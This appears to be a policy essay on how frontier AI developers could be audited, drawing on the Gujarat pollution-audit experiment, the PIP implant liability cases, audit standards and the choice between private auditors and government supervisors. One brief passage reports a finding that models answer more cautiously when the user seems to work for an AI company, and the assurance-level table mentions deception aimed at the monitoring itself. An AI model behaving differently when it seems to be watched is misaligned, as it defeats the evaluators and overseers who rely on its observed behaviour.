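- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings had matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

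The researchers also arranged back-checks at some plants under the old system to test how honest the usual audits were. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust) from boiler chimneys, but the back-checks found that 59 percent did. Auditors had also reported 73 percent of the plants as just under the limit (at least three quarters of it), compared with 19 percent in the back-checks. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

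The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at plants under the new one. So the improvement came at least partly from firms responding to their new incentives, not just from better firms joining the scheme.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. Their average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, gives this as 28 percent. J-PAL is a research network to which the researchers belong. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group raise the estimate. When the researchers limited the influence of the highest 1 percent of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had reason to think those readings were genuine.

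Nearly all the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator often threatened to close plants that exceeded a limit more than tenfold, or cut off their power, but rarely did so to plants slightly over. Honest reports changed plants' behavior where the plants had a penalty to fear. Under either system, about three in ten plants filed no audit report.

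### What the experiment cannot separate

Every plant in the new system got all the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Most of the effect might have come from random assignment or from the back-checks.

Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy payments began. Auditors who had recently had a back-check also reported more accurately at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised that someone might check those reports too. But the researchers did not randomise either of these, so something other than the payments and back-checks may explain the results.

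The researchers also argue that the parts support each other. If plants still chose their auditors, lenient auditors would still win business, even if a central fund paid them. An auditor paid a generous flat fee could keep the money and invent the readings if nobody checked them. This reasoning is plausible, and it gives legislatures a reason not to copy only the cheapest part.

Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. Software matches auditors to plants, so neither the auditors nor the regulator can influence the choice, and plants pay a fixed fee. The new rules also required double-checking of auditors' work, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. J-PAL gives no figures for how well the statewide system works. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the people double-checking the audits could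 start colluding with the auditors.

### Taking the choice and the fee away from AI developers

The conflict of interest in Gujarat closely resembles the one in Illinois, where the developer will also choose and pay its auditor. Illinois bans fees that depend on the result, but this doesn't remove the problem, because an auditor can still lose next year's contract over an unfavorable report. A reputation for honesty may be worth more to a Big Four firm than to a small environmental auditor, but Duflo and colleagues point out that recent American history gives little reason to rely on reputation alone, even in a market with very few firms.

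Pooled funding would be fairly easy to arrange. Large developers in Illinois must already share the cost of administering the act, and the state could collect audit fees the same way and pay the auditors itself. The fees would have to be high enough to cover a thorough audit. Developers differ from one another much more than textile plants do, so an hourly rate with an agreed budget might work better than a flat fee.

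Random assignment is harder with so few auditors. A regulator could draw from the licensed firms that have no conflict of interest with the developer, but sometimes only one might be left. An auditor also needs months to learn how a developer works. For complex work like this, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year. Three years might be reasonable, and the developer might be allowed to object once on stated security grounds, since it would have to open sensitive files to a firm it did not choose.

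Back-checks would suit compliance audits because a second team could check the same test log to see whether the test came before the release. If Illinois had six large developers and re-examined each audit with a 20 percent chance, it would do about one back-check a year, and in roughly one year in four it would do none. Rechecking a fifth of the findings in every audit would be better.

Paying assessors for accuracy would be a mistake in adequacy assessments. In Gujarat, a second reading of the same chimney was a good check on the first, but two honest experts can disagree about whether a developer's biological safeguards are strong enough. If their pay depended on agreeing, each would try to guess what the other would write. Officials could instead check whether the assessor looked at the important evidence and explained its reasoning.

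Rotating auditors is a limited remedy. Gujarat's three-year limit on auditing the same plant did not stop false reports, because a plant that lost one lenient auditor could hire another. Rotation would do more if a regulator picked the replacement, but each change would also lose scarce knowledge of the developer.

### People who have worked for the companies

Many people who understand frontier models learned about them at a frontier developer, and some will want to go back. A cooling-off period bars a person from auditing a recent employer, or from joining a client soon after an audit. California's AB 1405 kept a version of the first rule and dropped the second. The second seems the better one to keep, because an auditor who hopes to work for the developer soon has a stronger reason to please it than one who recently left.

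Auditors who used to work for the developer may still own shares in it, which can be worth far more than an audit salary. Waiting a year doesn't remove that conflict, so the law should require them to sell the shares or stay off the audit. Shares in a rival are also a problem, because the owner might gain from a harsh report. The Illinois act bans financial interests between the auditor and the developer it audits, but does not mention interests in competitors.

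Strict rules on all of this could disqualify a large part of a small profession. Rules that apply to individuals disqualify fewer auditors than rules that apply to whole firms. If one member of a ten-person team used to work for the developer, the firm can replace that person and keep the contract.

Nonprofits can avoid some of these problems by relying on donations. METR has done so, though developers have given it free access to their models. But donors may have their own interests, such as investments in a developer or strong views about AI risk, and a regulator should ask about those too.

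### What an auditor may owe, and to whom

An auditor that does careless work may have to answer to three parties. The first is the developer that hired it, which can sue for breach of contract or professional negligence, for example if the auditor leaked a trade secret. But the developer has little reason to sue over a report that was too favorable.

The state can fine auditors, stop them from working or prosecute them. The best-known example is the American response to Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after years of misleading accounts. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned large fees from selling it other services. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which put the auditors of listed companies under the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private nonprofit body that decides who may audit these companies, investigates auditors and fines them.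 The act also restricted the other services that auditors can sell to their clients and had a committee of the client's board, instead of its managers, hire the auditor.

Congress left companies paying their own auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of making companies change audit firms regularly, according to Duflo and colleagues, but Congress did not adopt the idea. In 2023 the board's inspectors found significant shortcomings in 46 percent of the audits they examined. The inspectors tend to pick riskier audits, so the figure for all audits is probably lower. The result still suggests that, two decades after the reform, inspections find many problems that audit firms had missed or tolerated.

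Third parties harmed by a bad audit have the most difficulty winning a claim against the auditor. American courts have often limited claims by investors who lost money because of a careless audit, since a single report could otherwise expose the auditor to an almost unlimited number of claims. Courts can be more open to claims for physical injury if the inspection was meant to protect the person who was hurt.

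### The breast-implant cases against TÜV Rheinland

A French company, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification firm, had approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. Under European law, PIP needed this approval to sell the implants. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, and PIP soon went into liquidation.

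PIP was insolvent, so women looked for someone else to sue. Taylor Wessing (2017), a law firm, describes how a German patient, Mrs Schmitt, claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland. She argued that TÜV Rheinland would have found the fraud if it had inspected PIP's invoices and delivery notes.

TÜV Rheinland argued that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants. A French appeal court cleared it in 2015, so hundreds of women had to pay back damages they had received, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held in Schmitt's case that certifiers have no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. But if there are signs that a device may not meet the rules, they must take all the steps needed to do their job. In 2018 France's highest court overturned the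 2015 decision (Medical Xpress, 2018).

The later cases depended on whether such signs existed. PIP bought none of the approved gel in 2004 but made about 20,000 of the implants that year, according to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest court, the Cour de cassation. Auditors had inspected PIP's purchasing department that November. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) considered the mismatch obvious and held TÜV Rheinland liable. It admitted 13,456 claims and rejected 6,205. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) put the award at €3,000 for each plaintiff, or about €40 million in all.

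TÜV Rheinland argued that comparing gel purchases with implants was complex because the auditors would have had to separate one gel from many other materials and allow for existing stocks. That is a fair defense for missing a year of low purchases, but the auditors should have asked about a year with none, even if existing stocks turned out to explain it.

In May 2023 France's highest court agreed that the mismatch justified a surprise visit. But it quashed the part of the Aix ruling that held the auditors liable for certified implants from April 2001, which was before the fraud began and more than three years before the audit that should have exposed it. A Paris court had made the opposite mistake by holding them liable only from September 2006, according to the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° Z 22-11.541* (2023).

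Accounts of these rulings differed. Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper, reported that they had definitively confirmed the certifier's liability. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) stressed that the court had quashed all or part of the earlier judgments and sent the matter to another appeal court, in Lyon. It also pointed out that the criminal courts had found TÜV Rheinland to be a victim of PIP's fraud, though a certifier can be a victim of fraud and still be at fault for missing it.

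An AI auditor could face a similar mismatch. Suppose a developer promises that a safety filter screens every conversation with its model. The billing records show a billion conversations in a month, but the filter's log shows 870 million. An auditor who has both figures should ask about the other 130 million, even if its contract only requires it to review procedures. The French rulings suggest that a court might hold it responsible for not asking.

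But a victim of an AI disaster would have more trouble proving that the auditor caused the harm. PIP could not lawfully have sold its implants without the certificate. An Illinois auditor cannot block a release, so it could argue that the developer would have released the model whatever the report said. It could also blame whoever misused the model.

### Whether liability makes auditors more careful

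Liability is meant to make auditors look harder by making them pay for what they miss. It works less well for catastrophes, because the damage can exceed everything the audit firm owns. Suppose an auditor could spend an extra $200,000 on sampling system logs, and this would lower the chance of a $1 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The extra work would be worth doing, since it would prevent $1 million of expected harm, and an auditor that had to pay for the whole disaster would do it. But if the firm has only $20 million, the work would save it just $20,000 in expected damages, so it would be cheaper to skip the sampling and risk bankruptcy.

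Lawsuits are also slow. French courts were still considering TÜV Rheinland's liability thirteen years after the fraud came to light, and few managers at a young audit firm would plan that far ahead.

A regulator can create a more immediate incentive by punishing poor work before anyone is hurt. If a back-check had a one in five chance of exposing the missing samples, and the firm would then lose $2 million of business, skipping the samples would cost the firm $400,000 on average, twice the cost of doing the work.

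The opposing argument, that unlimited liability would drive away the few competent auditors, has some force. A Big Four firm has a lot to lose and could decline the work, while a small nonprofit might not survive the legal costs of even a weak claim. Firms with few assets and little reputation would be the most willing to stay. There is no direct evidence from AI on how many would leave. In accounting, Arthur Andersen collapsed after prosecutors charged it with obstructing justice over the shredded Enron documents, and the Big Five became the Big Four. The Supreme Court overturned its conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Because a criminal charge brought the firm down, the case is weak evidence about negligence claims, but it shows how quickly a concentrated profession can lose one of its main firms.

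Insurance could help pay ordinary claims against auditors. EU law requires certifiers of medical devices to carry it unless the state covers their liability. An insurer can charge careless auditors more or insist on certain checks. But insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to base prices on, so they would probably exclude the largest losses or cap payouts.

Capping an auditor's liability makes the risk easier to insure. Germany, for example, limits what the auditor of a listed company owes for simple negligence to €16 million. A cap weakens the auditor's incentive to take care, though less so if the auditor could not have paid more than the cap anyway. It also leaves injured people with less compensation, unless the developer can pay the rest.

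A sensible compromise for AI auditors would be to cap liability for ordinary negligence at an amount they can insure, with no cap for auditors who knowingly or recklessly mislead. The FRONTIER Act goes further in shielding licensed assessors, because in a catastrophe it would protect even a reckless assessor who had not committed willful misconduct. That shield would be easier to accept if the bill also required regular back-checks of assessors' work. The developer should remain fully liable in any case, since it decides whether to release the model and earns most of the money from it.

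## Should audits be required before audit standards exist

Courts and licensing bodies can hold an auditor to account only if they can tell a careful audit from a careless one. In most professions, they do this by comparing the work with written standards. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but no such standards or practices are generally accepted yet for frontier AI safety.

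### The case for waiting

An audit needs criteria to judge a company against, methods of gathering evidence, and people trained to use both. Two honest auditors working without criteria can examine the same company and reach opposite results, and if they also lack methods, they have to rely on whatever documents the client hands over. NetChoice (2026) told Illinois legislators that the audit would become "theater". It said that giving the young market more time would not be enough, because the act does not set up a process for writing the missing standards.

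A useless audit report wastes money, but one that falsely reassures readers could do more harm. Suppose one developer in five has a serious hidden failure, and an immature audit finds 30 percent of such failures and never raises a false alarm. A clean report lowers the chance that a developer has such a failure from 20 percent to about 15 percent. A reader who assumed the audit catches 90 percent of failures would think the chance had fallen to about 2 percent.

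A mandate could also push people to fix a poor standard early. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) compared five audit reports with ASB 018, an American standard for auditing software that interprets DNA evidence. Under the standard, auditors are meant to restrict use of the software where they have seen it fail, but an audit can comply without setting any restriction. This also weakens the case for waiting for a standard, since audits could miss the purpose of one that already existed.

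### What an auditor could consult in December 2026

"Generally accepted auditing standards" are the rules for auditing a company's accounts. For other subjects, American accountants use attestation standards, which cover areas including planning, evidence and reporting. Their professional body, the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), is revising the attestation standards, partly to address emerging areas of assurance (AICPA (2026)). These standards apply to almost any subject, but they require criteria that are relevant, objective, measurable and complete.

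In an Illinois audit, the developer's framework supplies most of the criteria, and auditors already have rules for checking the clear promises in it. An accountant can check a promise such as "We will test every new model for biological risk before release" because it is measurable. Under the attestation standards, the accountant should decline to give an opinion on a promise that can't be measured, such as "We will take appropriate steps."

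An auditor who wanted to judge whether the safeguards were any good would find much less:

- ISO/IEC 42001, the standard to which Anthropic holds a certificate, covers whether management processes exist. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that it does not address whether the staff involved understand the systems.
- The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted guidance on automated benchmarks, which are tests that a computer runs and scores. NIST wrote that consistent evaluation practices were "only beginning to emerge".
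- NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), evaluates individual models. NIST lists an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, for example. A result like that describes one model but gives an auditor no standard for judging a developer's safeguards.
- AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, covers what evaluators should disclose, such as who they are and what limits the company placed on their access. It helps readers judge an evaluation but does not define a safe model.
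- Several frameworks cover AI security, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026) found no agreed procedures for checking whether companies comply with them.

Europe is further along with formal standards, though they cover other products. The European Commission asked for standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, later moved to August 2026, according to the Council of the EU. To save time, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) let drafts skip the final vote if the consultation went well, and left any comments for the next version. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that EN 18286 was adopted on 12 July 2026.

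That standard supports the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, not its rules for general-purpose models. Even for high-risk systems, the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, following the standard creates a legal presumption of compliance only after the Commission has reviewed it and listed it in the EU's Official Journal. A frontier auditor could borrow its approach to records and responsibilities, but would still have no European test of whether a biological safeguard is strong enough.

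Some audit methods are missing because of unsolved scientific problems, which a standards committee can't fix by agreeing on wording. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, found that models behaved slightly differently depending on who the user seemed to be, and tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the field does not really know how to solve this.

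### AVERI's assurance levels

The most detailed proposal for filling these gaps is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), ranging from one where the auditor relies mostly on what the company tells it to one where the auditor could detect a company that was trying hard to deceive it. The costs are rough estimates.

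| Level | Length | Main evidence | What it could miss | Cost | Readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests of one system, some internal documents, a few interviews | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 | Available |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Samples of logs, decision records, interviews across the company, repeats of some company tests | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
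| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models and decisions, continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Checks on hardware, unannounced inspections, several separate teams | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It concedes that AAL-1 would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields.

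If a developer promised to run a biological test before release but ran it two weeks after, an AAL-1 auditor might accept the company's statement that it had tested the model on time, while an AAL-2 auditor would compare the release checklist with the logs. The Illinois act doesn't specify a level, but an auditor would need something close to AAL-2 to answer the act's main question with much confidence. That audit could cost $1 million or more, as much as the maximum penalty for skipping it the first time.

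The levels would be most useful for judging how far to trust a report. They do not set how safe a company has to be, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for that. Several of the group work for organisations that could earn money from audits. AVERI plans pilots, but Brundage says in *The Launch of AVERI* that it is "not trying to be the auditors exactly".

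### The case for starting now

NetChoice's objection is much stronger against adequacy assessments than against compliance audits. A compliance auditor can see that a test log is dated two weeks after a release without a new standard. Auditors might disagree about whether the delay was material, but financial auditors make similar judgements about errors in accounts.

Supporters of early mandates also argue that demand creates auditors and standards, and there is some evidence for this. Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance* reports that many accounting firms already sell AI services such as risk assessments. Desai (2026) reports in *Schellman CEO* that the AICPA and the AI Underwriting Company now offer a combined security examination and technical test of AI agents, with quarterly retests.

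But a market can produce audits before anyone has shown that they work. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing how AI components work together, found that over 66 percent of the audits in its sample were only concepts or proposals, and that most of the sample had no independent outside auditor. Auditors can evidently also follow quickly once a standard exists. Sensiba, an audit firm, says the American accreditation body ANAB approved its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, less than a year after the standard was published.

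OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, a month before their minimum internal standards for safety controls are due. The commitments are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Desai, whose firm sells AI assurance, objects that the underlying accord does not define who may do the audits or what makes an auditor independent. If the auditors help write the January standards, they may later have to review their own work.

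The best argument for starting early is the risk of waiting. Singer and colleagues write in their Carnegie study that acting too soon can entrench ineffective policies, while delay can leave society exposed to serious risks. Europe took more than three years to go from requesting a standard on quality management to adopting one, although other industries have understood the subject for decades. At that pace, a request made today would produce a frontier standard in 2030. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) already finds that progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, and the institute is still working towards best practice that could "later inform" formal standards.

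Auditors also need access to companies to develop their methods, and without a mandate most companies have little reason to grant it.

### What came first in company audits

Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, argue that a lack of auditors is normal at this stage. They say the American securities laws of 1933 and 1934 built a profession around company audits. They co-founded an AI assurance company, so they would benefit if Illinois built a similar profession around AI audits.

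The auditing profession existed before the laws did, so their account overstates the laws' role. New York had licensed certified public accountants since 1896, and every state did so by the mid-1920s. In 1917 the Federal Reserve Board published suggested audit procedures that the accountants' own institute had prepared. Most companies on the New York Stock Exchange had outside auditors before Congress required them.

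Formal standards for financial audits came after the audits became mandatory. In 1938 investigators discovered that McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, had invented about $19 million of its $87 million in assets. Its auditors had not checked the stock in its warehouses or asked its customers to confirm their debts, because normal practice did not require either. The profession changed those practices in 1939. In 1941 the Securities and Exchange Commission began requiring auditors to state whether they had followed "generally accepted auditing standards", but the American Institute of Accountants did not publish a list of them until 1947 or adopt it until 1948.

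The phrase in the Illinois act was once a federal requirement with no agreed text defining it, and company audits continued. This is good evidence that a mandate can come before formal standards. It is weaker evidence that a mandate can come before an auditing profession, since accountants in 1933 already had licences, decades of practice and a common way of keeping accounts, though they still missed a large fraud.

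Cybersecurity audits spread through customer demand rather than legal mandates, according to Linford & Co's *AI Regulatory Compliance in 2026*. No law ever required a SOC 2 report, an accountant's report on how a service provider protects data. But large buyers began asking for independent assurance, and within a few years suppliers could not win big contracts without it. Linford & Co, itself an audit firm, thinks AI is now roughly where cloud computing was in 2010.

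Customer demand for audits probably won't be enough for catastrophic risk. A bank asks a vendor for a SOC 2 security report because a leak at the vendor would expose the bank's own customers' data. The bank has much less reason to pay for evidence that an AI model won't help a stranger make a biological weapon, because most of the victims would be people other than the bank and its customers.

### Ways to start before the standards are ready

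Illinois delayed the start of its audit requirement, and California's lawmakers proposed starting theirs in 2030, but a delay helps only if someone writes the standards in the meantime. NetChoice suggested that Illinois study the market first and apply the mandate only once the foundations were in place. That would avoid imposing a duty no one could meet, but opponents could argue for years that the foundations were not ready. A fixed date, with a review a year earlier, would put more pressure on everyone to get ready.

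Pilot audits would show which promises auditors can't check and how long an audit takes. They would probably attract the companies most confident of doing well, so their results might understate the problems at other companies. A law could reduce this bias by requiring every large developer to take part in one unpublished trial audit before the first public one.

Another option is to require limited assurance at first and a higher level later. Auditors would then promise only what they could deliver, though some readers would still take the report as confirmation that the developer manages risk well. The higher requirement might also never take effect. The EU planned to move company sustainability reports from limited to reasonable assurance, but in 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping the second stage.

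A regulator could write the standards itself. SB 1047 would have required this, but the standards would not have been due until a year after audits began. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a nonprofit body set standards, subject to government approval, with fixed general goals and detailed practices that can change. The body could start with existing rules, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board did in 2003 when it adopted the accountants' standards on an interim basis and replaced them over time. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body funded by the leading developers. Tech Policy Press' *AI systems are getting more powerful* objects that this would put the measurement inside the institutions being measured.

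These options work best together. A legislature could require compliance audits from a fixed date, require each audit report to state its assurance level, and give a regulator power to write and revise the rules. The legislature should pilot adequacy assessments before attaching penalties to them.

### Signs that a mandate came too early

The clearest test would be to give two qualified teams the same records and see whether they reach the same conclusions, which Brundage and colleagues include among their proposed measures of audit quality. High agreement can be misleading, because auditors who pass nearly everything will often agree by chance. If each team marked 90 percent of commitments as met, choosing them at random, the teams would still agree on about 82 percent, so agreement on 85 percent would be a bad result.

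Other signs would also suggest that the mandate had outrun the profession:

- Whistleblowers or incidents reveal breaches that were visible in records the auditor had examined.
- Developers make serious offers but can't find a competent firm without a conflict of interest.
- Auditors repeatedly report that they could not assess important commitments, and the share does not fall after the second or third round.
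- Developers replace specific promises with vague ones soon after audits begin.

A poor first round of audits would not by itself show that the mandate was premature, since auditors may learn more from one real audit than from years of planning. Finding serious breaches that companies had not noticed would count in the mandate's favour.

Illinois has not arranged to collect most of this evidence. Its act does not require a second team to repeat any audit, and the state may not hear about firms that turn down audit work. Brundage and colleagues want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public reports on audit capacity and quality, at least every quarter. Someone should also save copies of the developers' current frameworks, since companies could start weakening their commitments well before the first audits in 2028.

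## Private auditors or government supervisors

Better standards and higher fines would not change who does the examining, which under most of these laws and bills is a private firm. A government could send its own people instead. The main options differ in who examines the developer and who decides what to do about a bad finding:

- A private auditor chosen by the company examines, and a state attorney general decides whether to sue. Illinois uses this model.
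- A licensed private assessor examines, and the regulator that issued the licence decides. The FRONTIER Act would do this for the largest developers.
- A regulator's own inspectors examine the company when they have a reason to, and their agency decides. The EU's AI Office has powers of this kind.
- Resident examiners, who are also officials, work inside the company all year, and their agency decides.

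In aviation there is a further arrangement, in which the company's own employees examine its products on the government's behalf.

### Regulatory markets

The best-known theory behind licensed assessors comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. They set it out in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Under their proposal, a company would have to buy regulation from one of several licensed private firms, which would write the technical requirements as well as check that the company met them.

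For self-driving cars, for example, the government might set a maximum number of deaths per billion miles. One private regulator might require its clients to pass a long series of simulations, while another might install monitors in every car. Each manufacturer would pick a regulator, and the regulators would compete to reach the target more cheaply or with less disruption. The government would count the deaths and revoke the licence of any regulator whose clients missed the target, without having to write rules about software.

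One objection is that companies would pick the most lenient regulator. Something like this happened with credit ratings. American rules required many investors to rely on the ratings, but the sellers of securities paid for them. The official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that 83 percent of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. Bad forecasts of house prices explain part of the downgrades, but the agencies also knew that a seller could go to a competitor for a better rating.

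Hadfield and Clark answer that private regulators would not compete on quality, because each must reach the government's target to keep its licence. *Regulatory Markets* adds that the government needs enough expertise to measure the results, and that the threat of losing a licence must be realistic.

This works for car accidents, which are common enough to count, but not for catastrophes. If the target were less than a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe per developer per year, showing with 95 percent confidence that it had been met would take about 300 developer-years without a catastrophe, or 50 years with six developers. The government would have to use substitutes, such as how often hired attackers get past a model's safeguards. Officials would then have to judge whether those substitutes track the real danger, which is a form of the adequacy problem the scheme was meant to relieve them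 of.

*Both eyes open* (2023) uses evolutionary game theory to model a market for private regulators, and warns against governments paying them only when they catch unsafe behaviour. Companies would learn to behave well around a vigilant regulator, which would then earn nothing and have less reason to stay vigilant. The paper recommends paying regulators by default and withholding the money when they miss something they should have caught. This seems right, but someone else would have to discover what they missed. Government back-checks like those in the Gujarat experiment could do some of that.

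Another question in the paper is whether start-up regulators could survive or would sell themselves to AI companies. This worry is more serious because the regulators would have only a handful of frontier developers as customers, rather than hundreds.

### Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that a new aircraft design is safe, but for decades it has let private engineers do much of the work. Under the older system, the FAA appointed engineers at the manufacturer, and they reported to the agency. In 2009 Boeing moved to a newer system in which it selected and managed these employees itself. An FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw the roughly 1,500 Boeing employees who came to act for the agency.

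Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development, and some of the FAA engineers responsible for certifying the plane did not know this.

Several official inquiries followed. An international panel of aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, through groups that did not talk to one another, and so could not assess the system independently. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA.

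In September 2020, the House transportation committee documented cases in which these employees knew of safety concerns and did not pass them to the FAA. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39 percent of respondents had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts on other safety questions, so review by government engineers did not guarantee safety either.

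A committee appointed by the transportation secretary had judged delegation more favorably in January 2020, concluding that it was basically sound and needed improvement more than replacement. That view has some support. US passenger airlines had had almost no deaths in the previous decade, and the FAA estimated in 2019 that doing all the work itself would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

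Congress kept delegation but tightened the rules in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each new employee who acts for it, and managers who interfere with these employees' work can face penalties. In 2024 an expert panel found that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings.

The FAA lost the ability to judge the work it had delegated, and the same could happen to a small agency that licenses assessors of AI developers and reads their summaries. The FAA also certified the MAX as a variant of an older aircraft, so much of the scrutiny went to individual changes instead of how they worked together. The EU code's exemption for models that are "similarly safe or safer" relies on a similar comparison, made by the developer.

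### Resident examiners in banks and nuclear plants

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has cited bank supervision as a precedent for placing evaluators inside AI companies. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, keeps teams of examiners at the largest ones. A bank cannot make the examiners leave, and the law lets them examine all of its affairs and question its officers under oath. They can order the bank to fix a weakness, and the OCC can fine it, restrict its business or remove its managers.

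Government supervisors stationed inside a company still miss problems. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on derivatives trades, although the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) had roughly 65 examiners at the bank. A Senate investigation found that the trading unit had breached its risk limits more than 330 times in four months. The bank had reported breaches to the OCC in routine documents, but the examiners had not followed up. The bank had also stopped sending the OCC some reports on the unit. An examiner with access to every log at an AI developer would have the same difficulty knowing which ones to read.

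Wells Fargo employees under pressure to meet sales targets opened as many as 3.5 million accounts that customers may not have authorised. In 2017, the OCC reviewed its own supervision of the bank and called it untimely and ineffective. The review found that examiners had known of about 700 whistleblower complaints in early 2010 and had questioned a senior executive about them, but had not made sure that the bank investigated properly.

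Familiarity is one possible reason. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision of banks. He found that examiners were too deferential to them and afraid to speak up. One examiner told him that capture had set in within three weeks on the job.

Government supervisors can also compete for clients, as Hadfield and Clark's critics fear private ones would. American banks could switch regulators by changing their legal form. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007. The thrift office was funded by fees from the firms it supervised, and Washington Mutual alone paid 12 to 15 percent of the office's revenue. Examiners recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at Washington Mutual between 2004 and 2008, but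 the office did not force the bank to fix them. The bank collapsed in September 2008, and Congress later abolished the office. Auditors' leniency therefore comes more from the client's freedom to leave than from the auditors being private.

Nuclear regulators have firmer rules to keep inspectors from becoming too familiar with the people they inspect. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission posts resident inspectors, usually at least two, at every operating plant and normally reassigns them within seven years. Plant operators must give inspectors immediate access and may not announce that one is coming.

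Those rules did not help at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In late 2001 the Commission's staff drafted an order to shut the reactor for an inspection by the end of the year, then let it run until February. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten a hole almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a lining about a centimetre thick. The Commission had inspectors on site and the power to act, but its inspector general concluded that it had delayed largely to limit the owner's financial losses. An AI regulator asked to hold back a model worth billions would face the same pressure.

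### How the options compare

| | Auditor chosen by the company | Licensed assessor | Government inspector | Resident examiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Can hire specialists at market pay | Same, with a minimum set by the regulator | Limited by public pay and hiring rules | Same, but learns the company well |
| Speed | Usually one report a year | Twice a year in the FRONTIER Act | When the agency has a reason to look | Day to day |
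| Access to secrets | Company may set tight limits | Company may set narrower limits | Legal power to demand records | Legal power, used daily |
| Main route to capture | Fear of losing the client | Same, offset by fear of losing the licence | Lobbying and future jobs | Familiarity and future jobs |
| Power to compel changes | None | Can trigger the regulator's orders | The agency's own orders and fines | Same |
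| Public accountability | Redacted report | Redacted report; officials can see more | Legislature and courts; files often secret | Same |

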